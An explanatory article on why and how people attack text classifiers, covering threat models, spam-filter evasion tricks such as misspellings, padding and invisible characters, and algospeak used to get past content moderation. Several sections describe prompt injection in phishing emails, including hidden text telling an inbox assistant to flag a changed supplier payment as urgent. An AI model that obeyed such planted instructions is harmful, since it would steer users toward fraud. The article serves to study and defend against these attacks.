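# Why people attack text classifiers: evasion, manipulation of automated decisions, and the threat models behind adversarial text research

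## What is an attack on a text classifier, and what does a threat model specify?

A text classifier is a system that assigns a label or a score to a piece of text. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, social networks use them to find abusive posts, and schools and employers use similar software to grade essays or rank job applications. The results affect what happens to a text or its writer, so some writers have a reason to shape their text for the software. An attack on a text classifier is an attempt to write or alter a text so that the system gives a result its operator did not intend. Researchers in computer security and in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language, have studied such attacks since at least 2004, starting with spam filters.

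### From message to score to action

*Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Xie, Brophy and colleagues, 2022) defines a text classifier as a function *f* that maps a sequence of words *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) to a label *y* from a fixed set, such as "toxic" and "non-toxic". Most working classifiers compute a score before assigning a label. Suppose a platform's filter scores messages from 0 (harmless) to 1 (abusive), and the platform blocks everything that scores 0.80 or more. A message that scores 0.92 is blocked. The operator chooses both the threshold and the action, so the same message would appear if the threshold were 0.95, and a more cautious operator might send it to a human reviewer.

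The writer of the message cares only about the action, so a rewording that lowers the score to 0.79 works as well as one that lowers it to 0.05. The operator could make the attacker's job harder by lowering the threshold to 0.60, but this would cause more false positives (harmless messages that the filter blocks). Raising the threshold would have the opposite effect and cause more false negatives (harmful messages that the filter misses).

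An attacker can also succeed without getting the classifier to label a message as harmless. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, studied SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter with three labels: spam, not spam and unsure. They point out that in most such systems, the distinction that matters in practice is between mail the user sees and mail the user never sees, and the user sees "unsure" mail.

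Two kinds of system produce these scores. A trained classifier learns from examples that people have already labelled. In the usual formulation, training selects the function *f* that minimises

Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λρ(*f*),

where ℓ measures the error on each labelled example, ρ penalises complicated functions and λ sets the weight of that penalty. Low error on past examples promises low error in future only if future messages come from the same distribution as the old ones, which statisticians call stationarity. Ordinary users break that assumption slowly, as slang and topics change. Attackers break it on purpose, and Barreno and colleagues regard learning under that broken assumption as the crux of the whole problem.

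The other kind is a large language model prompted to judge. The operator writes an instruction, such as to rate how abusive a message is from 0 to 1, adds the message after it, and uses the model's answer as the score. Like a trained classifier, the model can misjudge a disguised insult. It also has a weakness that an ordinary trained classifier lacks, because it receives the operator's instruction and the stranger's message as one stretch of text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the reference taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, traces many security problems of language-model applications to this missing separation between instructions and data. It compares the problem to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command.

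Prompt injection is text in the judged material that the model treats as an instruction. NIST calls the attack "indirect" when it comes from a third party who controls a document the model will read, rather than from the model's user. For example, a job applicant might plant an instruction in a CV that an employer's model will screen. The instruction doesn't have to resemble a good qualification, so robust scoring is only a partial defense for these systems.

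### Evasion, decision manipulation and neighbouring attacks

A text built to fool a model is called an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines the term broadly as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to make the model err. Much of the research literature uses a narrower category, perturbations, which are changes to existing texts that the model had handled correctly. TextAttack, an open-source library for running such attacks, generates only perturbations, though its documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* notes that adversarial examples also include inputs that someone writes from scratch.

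For a perturbation, the formal condition is that *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*), where *x*′ is the altered text. Ideally, a human reader would still give both texts the same label. Xie and colleagues give examples from a film-review classifier that correctly labelled "the acting is amateurish" as negative. One automated attack misspelt the last word as "amateirish", and the label flipped to positive. Another replaced the word with "enthusiastic", which also flipped the label, but the new label was correct because the sentence had become praise. The second case should not count as a successful attack, because an altered text is valid only if people judge that it still carries the meaning the attacker needs.

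Evasion, in the everyday sense, means getting a text past a deployed classifier that should have flagged it. Decision manipulation means getting an automated judge to give a particular favourable result, such as a high grade or a top rank. Vassilev and colleagues use "evasion" for both, since in each case the attacker changes an input after deployment to change the prediction. The distinction is still useful because a student who wants an A needs much more control over the outcome than a scammer, who only needs the message not to be flagged, whatever its exact score.

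Poisoning and model extraction often appear alongside these attacks. Poisoning corrupts a classifier through its training data. Around 2016, attackers tried this on Gmail's spam filter by sending millions of emails to mis-train it. Model extraction, also called model stealing, uses repeated queries to recover a model's parameters or build a working equivalent, often to prepare a better-informed evasion attack.

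### From the Barreno taxonomy to NIST's

The vocabulary for sorting these attacks goes back to a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, took as their running example a system that detects intrusions into a computer network, and classified attacks along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack alters the training process, while an exploratory attack leaves the learned model alone and looks for its existing mistakes.
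- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets hostile input accepted as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular input or a few, and an indiscriminate attack succeeds with any member of a broad class.

The axes are independent, which gives eight classes of attack. Evasion is an exploratory integrity attack. It is targeted if a spammer must get one specific message through, and indiscriminate if the spammer needs any one of a hundred versions of a sales pitch to get through. The indiscriminate attack is easier because the filter has to stop all hundred versions.

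NIST's 2025 edition keeps the outline and expands it. Vassilev and colleagues first separate predictive systems from generative ones, then sort attacks by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. Integrity and availability remain as goals, and the edition adds privacy and, for generative models, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on a model's output. It also defines integrity more broadly than the Berkeley group did. The 2006 definition covered only hostile input that passes as normal, but an integrity violation now includes any prediction that the attacker has manipulated to serve their own ends, which better describes an attack that produces a flattering grade. A language model prompted to judge falls between NIST's two main branches because it is a generative model doing a predictive job, and attacks from both branches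 apply to it.

The word "targeted" has changed its meaning. Today, a *targeted* attack aims at a chosen wrong label, while an *untargeted* attack succeeds with any wrong label. In Gilmer and colleagues' example of a cat picture, the targeted attacker succeeds only if the model labels it, say, a dog, and the untargeted attacker succeeds with any label except "cat". In 2006, Barreno and colleagues used "targeted" to describe the input. A spammer with one specific message to deliver is targeted in their sense, regardless of the labels. Readers who move between the security literature and the language-processing literature can easily confuse the two senses.

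### The parts of a threat model

Barreno and colleagues (2010) define a threat model as a profile of the attacker that describes motivation and capabilities. A usable threat model must also specify what the defender can do in response. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) complain in *Adversarial Examples* that most publications on such attacks neglect the threat model and almost none describe the defender's capabilities.

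**Goal.** When a classifier has only two labels, untargeted and targeted attacks are the same, because the only possible error on an abusive message is to call it acceptable. The difference matters with five grades, because a student whose essay deserves a C wants a higher grade, and an untargeted attack could produce an F. Serban and colleagues list a third, weaker goal, reducing the classifier's confidence, and note that the literature on adversarial examples has not explored it. This can be enough for an attacker if the system only blocks messages that score above a threshold. If the blocked message's score falls from 0.92 to 0.75, the platform publishes it even though the model still rates it as more likely abusive than not.

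The attacker's goal also determines which kind of error they want the classifier to make. When Xie and colleagues generated attacks on the training domains of three abuse detectors, they altered only toxic comments that the classifier had correctly caught, reasoning that few people want their harmless text to look toxic. That is a sensible default, but an attacker may want the opposite error when the text or traffic belongs to someone else. For example, Barreno and colleagues mention a merchant who wants a security system to block visitors to a competitor's shop.

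A threat model specifies what the attacker knows about the classifier. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's internal parameters and can calculate which changes to the input would move the score most. An attacker with black-box access can only submit texts and see the output, which may include a score or only a decision. With score access, the attacker might learn that one rewording lowered a message's score from 0.92 to 0.85 while another left it unchanged, and can use that to choose the next attempt. With decision-only access, the attacker would learn only that both versions were blocked. Gray-box access covers the cases between white-box and black-box, such as knowing the type of model but not its parameters.

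Barreno and colleagues observed in 2006 that an attacker could use even a reply as brief as "Request denied" to map which inputs a system accepts. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary the system draws could need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space, but one who knows the learning algorithm might need only a few well-chosen probes. An attacker can also avoid most of the probing by training a substitute model, attacking it with full knowledge of its parameters, and sending the results to the real target, since adversarial examples often transfer from one model to another.

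Security researchers tend to assume a well-informed attacker. Barreno and colleagues prefer to overestimate the attacker's capabilities, and Vassilev and colleagues justify white-box studies as tests against the worst case, while calling black-box attacks the most practical. It is reasonable to study either kind of attack, but they test different things. A white-box attack is a hard test, so a defence that fails it may still hold against people who can see only whether their post went up.

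A threat model specifies which **changes are permitted** and whether the attacker must start from a given text or may write a new one. An attacker can alter the pixels of a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice, but any difference between two texts is visible, as TextAttack points out. Researchers therefore require the changed text to stay similar to the original by some measure, either of appearance (a few altered characters) or of meaning (a paraphrase). A real attacker must also preserve the payload, which is the link, offer or insult without which the message would be useless.

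The **query budget** is the number of attempts an attacker can make before the money runs out or the defender steps in. TextAttack reports a small run of DeepWordBug, an attack that makes small character changes, against a classifier of film reviews. The classifier got 43 of the 200 test reviews wrong without any interference, so the software attacked the other 157 and succeeded with 128, an attack success rate of 81.5%. It changed about 15.5% of the words, or roughly three words in a review of average length, and used 32.7 queries on average. Running 33 queries on a researcher's own computer costs practically nothing, but someone who loses an account after ten blocked posts could not complete the average attack. The success rate leaves out the 43 reviews that the software skipped, although a real attacker would welcome texts that already pass.

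Cost in a threat model can include more than the number of queries. In their 2010 framework, Barreno and colleagues give the attacker and the defender each a cost function, which assigns a number to every label a given input might receive and counts benefits as negative costs. For simplicity, they usually assume that one side's loss is the other side's gain, though they say their arguments do not depend on this assumption.

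When a threat model specifies enough of these details, it can be possible to calculate how much work an attacker must do for a given gain against a given defender. In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues work through a deliberately simple poisoning case. A detector accepts any data point inside a sphere of fixed radius, centred on the average of its training data, and keeps retraining on the points it accepts. The attacker feeds it points at the edge to move the sphere toward a forbidden spot. If the sphere is initially based on *N* legitimate points, moving it by *D* radii takes at least *N*(*e*ᴰ − 1) attack points. With 1,000 legitimate points, that is about 1,700 attack points for a shift of one radius and about 6,400 for two. Barreno and colleagues did not present the detector as realistic, and the bound does not cover evasion.

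A threat model should state whether the attacker or the defender moves first. If attackers settle on a method before the defender builds the classifier, the defender can collect samples of their work and train on them, which Gilmer and colleagues call a significant advantage. If the defender moves first, the classifier has to withstand every method an attacker might devise after studying it. Deployed systems usually go through many rounds of attackers probing and operators retraining, so a threat model should also state how often the defender can update the classifier and what each side observes between rounds.

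Results can differ greatly depending on this choice. Xie and colleagues built detectors to tell attacked texts from untouched ones, using about 1.5 million successful attacks from twelve publicly available methods. The detectors were right 84 to 97% of the time when they had information from the same model that the attacker had targeted, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. Those attacks were adapted to the classifier but not to the detectors, which were built afterwards. Researchers had proposed similar detectors for image recognition, and Carlini and Wagner designed attacks specifically to evade them, getting past ten detection methods, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

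## Why do spammers and phishers try to fool filters?

Most people who attack email filters do it for money, and a message earns nothing until somebody reads it and buys, clicks, pays or replies. The message must therefore persuade its reader as well as get past the filter, but changes that help it evade the filter often make it less convincing.

A 2004 post to a python.org mailing list, *spam classification breaker*, describes a trick that runs into this conflict. The spammer sends an advert as a reply to something the recipient once posted in public, and quotes the recipient's text. A filter trained on that person's mail will almost certainly treat those words as innocent, and people look at replies to their posts. The writer had seen the trick used, but very rarely. It cost far more than sending one message to millions of addresses, and it made a poor sales pitch.

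### What the sender needs the reader to do

Spammers who advertise want people to buy something. In *Filtering Spam E-mail on a Global Scale* (2004), Hulten, Goodman and Rounthwaite analysed more than two million messages that Hotmail users had sorted into spam and good mail in 2003. The spam they sampled offered financial services, Viagra, college diplomas, software and much else, and about 16% of it advertised pornographic websites. An advertiser's payload is the offer and a way to accept it, and it is hard to sell Viagra without naming it. According to an attendee's notes from a 2004 conference on email and spam, posted on an Apache Software Foundation wiki, the economist Hal Varian reported that a fifth of US residents admitted to buying products from spam.

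Credential thieves want a password, so their messages usually link to a fake login page. Because they have no product to describe, they can invent any reason to click, and they can rewrite a blocked message much more freely than an advertiser can. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a campaign from April 2026 that used notices about a workplace code of conduct. The attackers intercepted each login as it happened, which defeats many forms of two-step verification. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape*, the company detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, credential theft was the most common aim, and 78% of email threats relied on a link.

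An invoice fraudster may not need a link. Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox* (2026) describes how Australia's cyber security agency distinguishes mass phishing from business email compromise, in which criminals take over or imitate the account of a supplier or an executive to redirect a payment. The email contains a plausible request and a bank account number. Both are common in ordinary business mail, so a filter that looks for suspicious words has little to detect. The fraud depends mainly on the reader trusting the sender. Loan fraudsters are more like advertisers, because their bait is an offer of credit and they can't easily leave out words such as "funding".

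A sender can change almost anything in a message except the payload, so filters have good reason to look for it. *The Game Goes On* (Thomas and Samosseiko, 2006) lists blocking the "call to action", meaning the web address or phone number, among the standard methods of spam filters. Some spammers responded by disguising the address. Microsoft's *A new(ish) spam in my inbox* reproduces an advert for cheap electronics with its web address broken up by spaces and brackets. This prevents an address filter from finding a match, but readers who want to buy have to put the address back together by hand, and some will presumably give up.

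### Misspellings, padding and pictures

The early contest was mostly about individual words, because of how the filters worked. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular type in the early 2000s, learns how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail, then adds up the evidence as if the words were independent:

log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(*w*ᵢ | spam) / P(*w*ᵢ | legit)]

If the total score exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. A drug's name that appears in 20% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail adds log 20, or about 3.0, to the score. A word such as "meeting" that appears in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail subtracts log 5, or about 1.6, so two such words cancel out the drug's name. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003), the programmer who had popularised these filters, concluded that spammers could get past them only by adding more good tokens or using fewer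 bad ones. Spammers were trying both, but his own filter was still catching over 99.7% of spam.

Spammers misspell words to remove the tokens that filters associate with spam. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reported on a talk at MIT by John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile. He pointed out that most people understand "V1agra", although a simple word-blocker may miss it. An adaptive filter soon learns the new spelling, but American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* noted that a computer could generate random variants. The notes on Apache's wiki also cover a talk by Hulten about spam sent to Hotmail in 2003 and 2004. Disguised words appeared in 20% of spam by 2004, and the average number of tricks per message had risen from 1.33 to 1.73 in about a year. Over the same period, the share of spam selling Viagra and similar products, whose names filters already looked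 for, doubled from 17% to 34%.

Spammers pad messages with words that filters associate with legitimate mail. In January 2004, vogt (2004) posted *spam with anti-bayesian parts* to a security mailing list, describing spam that consisted of two lines of advertising and twenty lines of random words. The filter had given it a 70% probability of being spam, which was too low to block it. The poster wondered why spammers didn't copy real text from a news site instead. Zdziarski (2004) replied the same day that some did, and that the padding made spam easier to recognise for any filter that had learned which words spammers were using.

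Experiments soon showed that the choice of added words mattered a great deal. *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) reviews two attacks on POPFile that Graham-Cumming had presented in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 spams to a single user, each with random words and a hidden remote image that signalled if the message arrived, and trained a second filter on the results. This produced a small set of words that did get spam delivered, but he considered the attack impractical, and a user could stop it by switching off remote images. Paul Graham had already pointed out in 2002 that the most innocent words, such as the names of one's friends, are different for every recipient, so a spammer who writes to millions of people can't learn them all.

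But large email providers also used shared filters, and one list of words could work against everybody behind such a filter. For *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One filter used naive Bayes and the other used maximum entropy, a related method that sets the weights of all words together. They calculated how many extra words a spammer needed to get half of the blocked spam through. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers were already using them. Common English words worked better, but a spammer usually needed more than a thousand of them. The most effective attack without feedback from the filter used words that were much more frequent in public English texts than in a public archive of spam. An attacker who could send test messages and see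 which ones the filter blocked needed far fewer words.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes: words (test messages) | Maximum entropy: words (test messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Public word lists, no feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The maximum entropy filter made fewer errors on ordinary mail than the other filter, but an attacker with feedback needed fewer added words to get past it. Lowd and Meek thought 100,000 test messages a reasonable number to send in order to get 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. They called padding messages with extra words one of the most common techniques in use, though they suspected that spammers at the time did it less systematically. They did not test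 whether readers would still respond to an advert followed by a hundred stray words.

Retraining was the only remedy they found effective. Without it, the attacks with feedback cut the amount of spam the filters blocked by 63% to almost 100%. After retraining on messages that included padded spam, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before any attack. Once enough spammers use a good word, it no longer helps spam get through, so a spammer who depends on padding has to keep finding new words.

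Graham-Cumming's 2006 article also describes an attack that spammers had little reason to use. He flooded a filter with junk messages, each containing one invented word, which diluted its statistics about real spam words. It took 341,700 junk messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spams delivered. He concluded that attacks of this kind were real, but either impractical or easy to defeat. He also noticed that companies selling other kinds of filter tended to call Bayesian filters easy to fool, while the makers of Bayesian filters said the opposite.

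Image spam puts the offer in a picture, where a person can read it but a filter that looks only at words has nothing to score. Slides by Graham-Cumming (2003) include a message made up entirely of pictures that linked to a website. POPFile treated the web addresses in the message's code as words, since the spammer still needed to send buyers to a website. Other filter makers compared incoming pictures with known spam, and spammers began to vary the picture in each copy.

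### The invisible characters of February 2026

Spammers were still breaking up words more than twenty years later. On 3 September 2026, Microsoft (2026) described a large campaign that offered business loans and credit lines. The sender had inserted an invisible character into financial words, so that "funding" looked normal on screen but a filter searching for that exact word would miss it. Machine-learning filters might also have trouble, because they usually split text into familiar fragments before scoring it, and might receive "funding" as "fun", an unknown symbol and "ding". The trick does not affect filters that remove invisible characters first or that read a picture of the message as a person would see it.

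Microsoft's *Trend-spotting email techniques* (2021) had already described phishing emails with invisible characters inside keywords. The 2026 sender chose characters from a nearly abandoned part of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. During 2025, AI security researchers had made these characters well known as a way to hide instructions that a language model can read and a person can't. Microsoft's analysts found the campaign while searching email for such instructions, but they found none in the messages they sampled. Microsoft suggests that the sender got the idea of using these characters from AI security research, which is plausible, but the timing is the only evidence.

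Microsoft's search matched about 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. During the first weeks, the daily count was between 1 million and 2.37 million on weekdays and almost zero at weekends. By late March it had fallen by roughly 80%, and heavy use of the characters ended after 15 May. A single cluster of sender domains with financial names, 148 of them on 9 February alone, accounted for about 96% of the flagged volume. The sixtyfold jump therefore reflects one operation adopting the trick, and we can infer little from it about how many other spammers use it. That operation was already sending mail before it adopted the characters and continued after it dropped them.

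These are counts of detections, not of successful deliveries. Microsoft gives no figures for how many messages reached an inbox, how many people clicked or how much money anyone lost. Other parts of its filter, such as checks on the sender's reputation and the links, flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the invisible characters. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* concluded that the campaign had failed, which goes further than Microsoft did. One per cent of 1.3 million is still 13,000 messages in a day, and the data doesn't include mail to people with other filters. The figures also can't show whether the characters helped the sender, because that would require sending the same messages with and without them and comparing the results.

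The campaign went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform whose good reputation could make the messages look like ordinary marketing. In a statement that Microsoft printed in full, ActiveCampaign said it had tested the technique on its own moderation system. It said that messages with invisible characters received the same verdicts as the plain versions, and that the system treats heavy use of such characters as suspicious. The company also said it was expanding its use of AI to catch abusive senders earlier. If the test reflects how the system worked in February, the invisible characters did not get the campaign past ActiveCampaign's moderation, and the sender was probably trying to fool the recipients' filters. ActiveCampaign did not say how the accounts were able to send millions of messages a day.

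Microsoft also noted that legitimate email almost never contains these characters, except in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, so a filter that looks for them can identify the campaign with few false alarms. Zdziarski had made essentially the same point about random words in 2004.

### Harmless text for AI filters

Padding has also come back, and senders now hide it from the reader. *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, a May 2026 post by Bertiger and Wescott for the email security company Sublime Security, describes two phishing emails that contained long passages of harmless text hidden from the recipient. A fake cloud-storage renewal contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter, and a fake health-insurance notice contained a scene in which colleagues calmly discuss the draft of a guide. Hiding the text removes the old conflict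 between fooling the filter and persuading the reader, because the reader sees only the lure while the filter processes all the text.

Bertiger and Wescott believe the senders wanted AI-based filters to judge the messages harmless. That is a reasonable inference from the text, but no sender has confirmed it, and the same padding could work on a word-counting filter. Bertiger and Wescott call the tactic indirect prompt injection, but neither passage contains an instruction for a model to follow. The tactic is closer to the good-word attack of 2005, with whole paragraphs in place of word lists. Lowd and Meek had predicted this step, suggesting that spammers could copy suitable paragraphs from the internet or have a language model write them.

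Sublime's filter caught both messages. In IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt injection tricks not for humans but AI*, Wescott says "We did not see it work", though he could imagine a situation in which it would. He had seen a few dozen distinct cases in the week of the interview. A security company's examples come mostly from messages that somebody caught, so they are evidence that attackers think a tactic is worth trying, but a poor guide to how often it succeeds.

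Barracuda, another company that sells email security, gives a larger count, also of detections. Its *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026) reports more than a million such emails between April and July 2026, in a campaign that promised shoppers rewards and gift cards. The hidden text consisted of random stories and project notes, full of words such as "puppy" and "training" to outweigh "rewards" and "expires". Barracuda points out that generative AI can write a different story for every email at almost no cost. This weakens the 2005 remedy of retraining, which works best when many messages share the same padding, but a filter can still look for the lure and the link.

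Some senders address the filter's model directly. Scholten and Filar (2026), in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection*, report a credential-theft campaign in which a button to review a document led, through several redirects, to a fake login page. Far below the button was a passage that imitated technical data from a web browser and the inner voice of an AI assistant, apparently to stop an AI scanner from noticing the phishing. Sublime's system flagged these emails too. This is prompt injection in the strict sense, which Sublime rarely sees, because almost all the AI-directed attacks it finds use harmless hidden text. As with misspelling and padding, the sender only needs the filter to classify the email as harmless.

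### When the target is the assistant's summary

Some attackers also try to make AI assistants that summarise a person's inbox draw attention to a malicious email. *Threat Spotlight* (Barracuda, 2025), a post from July 2025, reported emails with hidden prompts for such assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers Barracuda's findings of 7 October 2026 about a campaign that targeted both filters and assistants. The visible part of the email offered a password-protected attachment, which many filters can't inspect, and a hidden part gave instructions to the assistant. If the recipient overlooked the email, the assistant's summary might describe it as legitimate or urgent and lead them back to it.

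These emails relied on something other than their hidden instructions to pass the spam filter. The sample came from a public-sector domain, had the same address as sender and recipient, and carried a trusted spam score. The hidden instructions were meant to help persuade the recipient, which earlier spammers had left to the visible text. This is decision manipulation because the attacker needs the assistant to make a particular statement, such as that a payment is due, and a summary that only omits a warning is of little use. In one of Barracuda's examples, hidden text in an invoice email told the assistant to list a change to a supplier's payment details as an urgent task in its summary. An employee might accept such a request from their own software even if they would distrust it from a stranger.

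Barracuda did not say how widespread the October campaign was, and Mascellino does not report how many assistants followed the instructions. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed prompt injection victims.

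## Who tries to get past content moderation, and for what reasons?

In content moderation, a platform checks what its users post and may remove a post, hide it or limit how many people see it. Large platforms automate much of this work. On TikTok, software checks each new video, and human moderators review the ones it flags. A platform can also leave a post up but stop recommending it to strangers, which users call shadowbanning when the platform doesn't tell them.

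Harassers and extremists try to get past content moderation so that readers will see messages the platform bans. Sellers of prohibited or fraudulent goods do it to reach customers, and people who live under state censorship do it to discuss forbidden subjects. Ordinary users, who often have broken no rule, disguise their words because they expect the software to flag them by mistake.

Most of these writers have an advantage over spammers, whose readers are strangers with no reason to puzzle over "V1agra". People who follow a comedian or belong to a political group want to understand the posts they read, so they will work out an odd spelling if they don't already know it. Changes that any person would notice therefore have little downside for the writer, as long as the software fails to detect the meaning.

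### Algospeak and the cooperative reader

The best-known example is algospeak, a vocabulary users developed to keep automated moderators from recognising certain subjects. "Seggs" means sex, "corn" means porn and "unalive" means kill, die or suicide. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, explain it with a theory of conversation that separates the people a speaker addresses from bystanders who overhear. Human readers are the addressees and the moderation software is the bystander. In an article on the French site Boursorama, the linguist Anne Gensane contrasts algospeak with older slang, which often served to shut out other people. She describes algospeak as a kind of complicity between the writer and the reader, who has to piece clues together and may still not understand.

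That risk limits how far a writer can go. Fillies and colleagues propose that understanding falls along an S-shaped curve as the writer alters more of the message:

share of readers who understand = 1 / (1 + exp[*k*(*m* − *m*₀)])

*m* is the amount of alteration, *m*₀ is the amount at which half the readers no longer understand the message, and *k* sets how steeply understanding falls. A second curve of the same shape describes how often the software detects the message. The writer wants to alter the message enough to reduce detection while readers can still understand it.

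Fillies and colleagues tested this with a simulated attack on misinformation detection. They wrote twenty false statements about COVID-19 and altered up to half the words in each, starting with the most important ones. They used seven methods of disguise at five levels of alteration, which produced 700 texts. Seven language models then judged whether each text contained misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to restore the original words. Replacing 2.7 words with code words was enough to get half the statements past GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. But after a single replacement, the model could restore the code word only 40% of the time. By contrast, it could usually restore misspelled words, and it still flagged more than 80% of the misspelled statements at the highest level of alteration.

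With code words, the model's ability to interpret the text collapsed well before detection did, so code words would be a bad choice for readers with no more background than the model. But the study had no human readers, and a model processing a code word for the first time is more like a newcomer than a regular follower, who has seen "corn" a hundred times and doesn't have to decode it. Fillies and colleagues expect communities with more shared background to tolerate heavier disguise, which probably explains why code words are so common in practice.

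Gensane points out that a code word loses its value once a filter recognises it, although some code words survive as ordinary slang. Popularity makes a code word easier for readers to understand but also easier for the platform to notice.

### Ordinary users who expect a mistake

*How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) uses interviews to study why creators disguise harmless subjects. It finds that creators use algospeak to avoid unjust penalties, and that using it often gets in the way of making good videos.

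In June and July 2022, nineteen TikTok creators in the United States, Britain and Canada described such penalties to interviewers. One, who made educational videos about sexual assault, lost a video after writing out the word "harassment", which the system apparently took as a sign of harassment. A sex educator lost a video with an anatomical diagram and complained that explicit videos stayed up. Several believed that TikTok treated LGBTQ+ and Black creators more harshly. Besides changing spellings, some creators whispered risky words, and some added the caption "fake body" to videos of people in revealing clothes, hoping the software would not class them as nudity. Most thought algospeak worked, though they had noticed TikTok starting to detect terms such as "seggs", and several found that a completely new word lasted longer than a misspelling. The interviewers had looked for people who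 already used algospeak, so these accounts can't show how often TikTok's software makes mistakes.

In August 2026 the Hindustan Times reported on Tanaya Narendra, an embryologist and one of India's best-known sexual health educators. Two years earlier, Meta had flagged a handful of her videos for sexual content and told her that it would no longer recommend her account to people who didn't follow it. She considered appeals a waste of time and changed her vocabulary instead. She now writes "seggs" for "sex" in her subtitles and uses invented or childish names for the genitals. This undermines part of her message, since she tells her audience to name body parts correctly and without shame.

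Many creators depend on reach for their income. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes algospeak as a response to shadowbanning and raises the question of how creators can earn a living if a platform keeps suppressing their work.

News organisations also disguise words. In the Press Council of South Africa's *The other side of content moderation*, the journalist Marzano says TikTok sometimes flags videos about drugs or extremism from the German broadcaster DW almost immediately, so her team puts symbols, numbers and asterisks into the sensitive words. The team avoids euphemisms such as "corn" because DW publishes in 32 languages, and people outside one language or group may not understand them.

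In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Marzano insists that her team is not censoring itself. Kendra Calhoun, an anthropologist interviewed in *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (Yates, 2024), calls the general practice "linguistic self-censorship". Both descriptions can be accurate, because DW still publishes the story, while Narendra has given up words she thinks her audience needs to hear.

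### Does the list of forbidden words exist?

Many creators act as if platforms kept a secret list of words that reduce a post's reach. Nobody outside the platforms has seen such a list, and the Hindustan Times notes that there is no approved guide to what is acceptable. One of the creators interviewed in 2022 inferred a list because TikTok had deleted the sound from a video that named a sex toy. Another spoke openly about abortion rights and doubted that TikTok was checking for the word "abortion".

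Creators mostly rely on trial and error to learn which words to avoid, and this gives them only weak evidence. A video's audience size varies for many reasons, and a creator who writes "seggs" and gets a normal audience never finds out how many people would have seen the video with "sex" instead. Some terms do trigger an automatic response. In June 2022, a TikTok search for "sewer slide", meaning suicide, returned a notice instead of videos, but this doesn't show that TikTok also limited the reach of videos containing the phrase.

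The platforms could settle the matter by publishing their criteria, but according to EFF, a digital rights group, they refuse because they say spammers and scammers would take advantage. EFF answers that a sound security system should work even when the adversary understands it, and that secrecy harms creators when the software suppresses their work by mistake. The platforms' worry is reasonable, since the simulated spammers in Lowd and Meek's experiments needed far fewer words to get past a filter once they could test what it blocked. Secrecy also leads honest users to disguise more words than they need to. Suppose a creator believes there is a 5% chance that a word will make a video lose its whole audience. Disguising the word is worthwhile if the disguise puts off fewer than 5% of viewers, even if the belief is wrong. The popularity of algospeak is therefore poor evidence of what the filters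 block.

### Extremists, harassers and harmful communities

Extremists use the same methods to spread messages that platforms have better reasons to remove. For VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), Francesca Gentile and Isabella Gomez O'Keefe studied the comments on one TikTok video, the Daily Mail's post about Elon Musk's speech and gesture at Donald Trump's inauguration. By 26 January 2025, the video had 70 million views and 131,000 comments. They found emojis, numbers and symbols that referred to neo-Nazi ideas or stood for ethnic groups. Some commenters explained how to use the codes correctly, which helps newcomers understand the message but also shows moderators who read the comments what the codes mean.

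Gentile and Gomez O'Keefe argue that these codes help extremists avoid moderation and strengthen their sense of belonging to a group. The two motives can't be distinguished from the comments alone. A number that signals membership would be useful even on a site without moderation, so a coded comment is not always an attack on a classifier. The researchers chose the video for its high engagement and did not estimate how common such comments are on TikTok.

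A harasser can't count on the same goodwill from the target of an insult. But the target only has to recognise the word, and most people recognise a familiar insult with one letter changed. The harasser may also want the approval of onlookers, who will cooperate.

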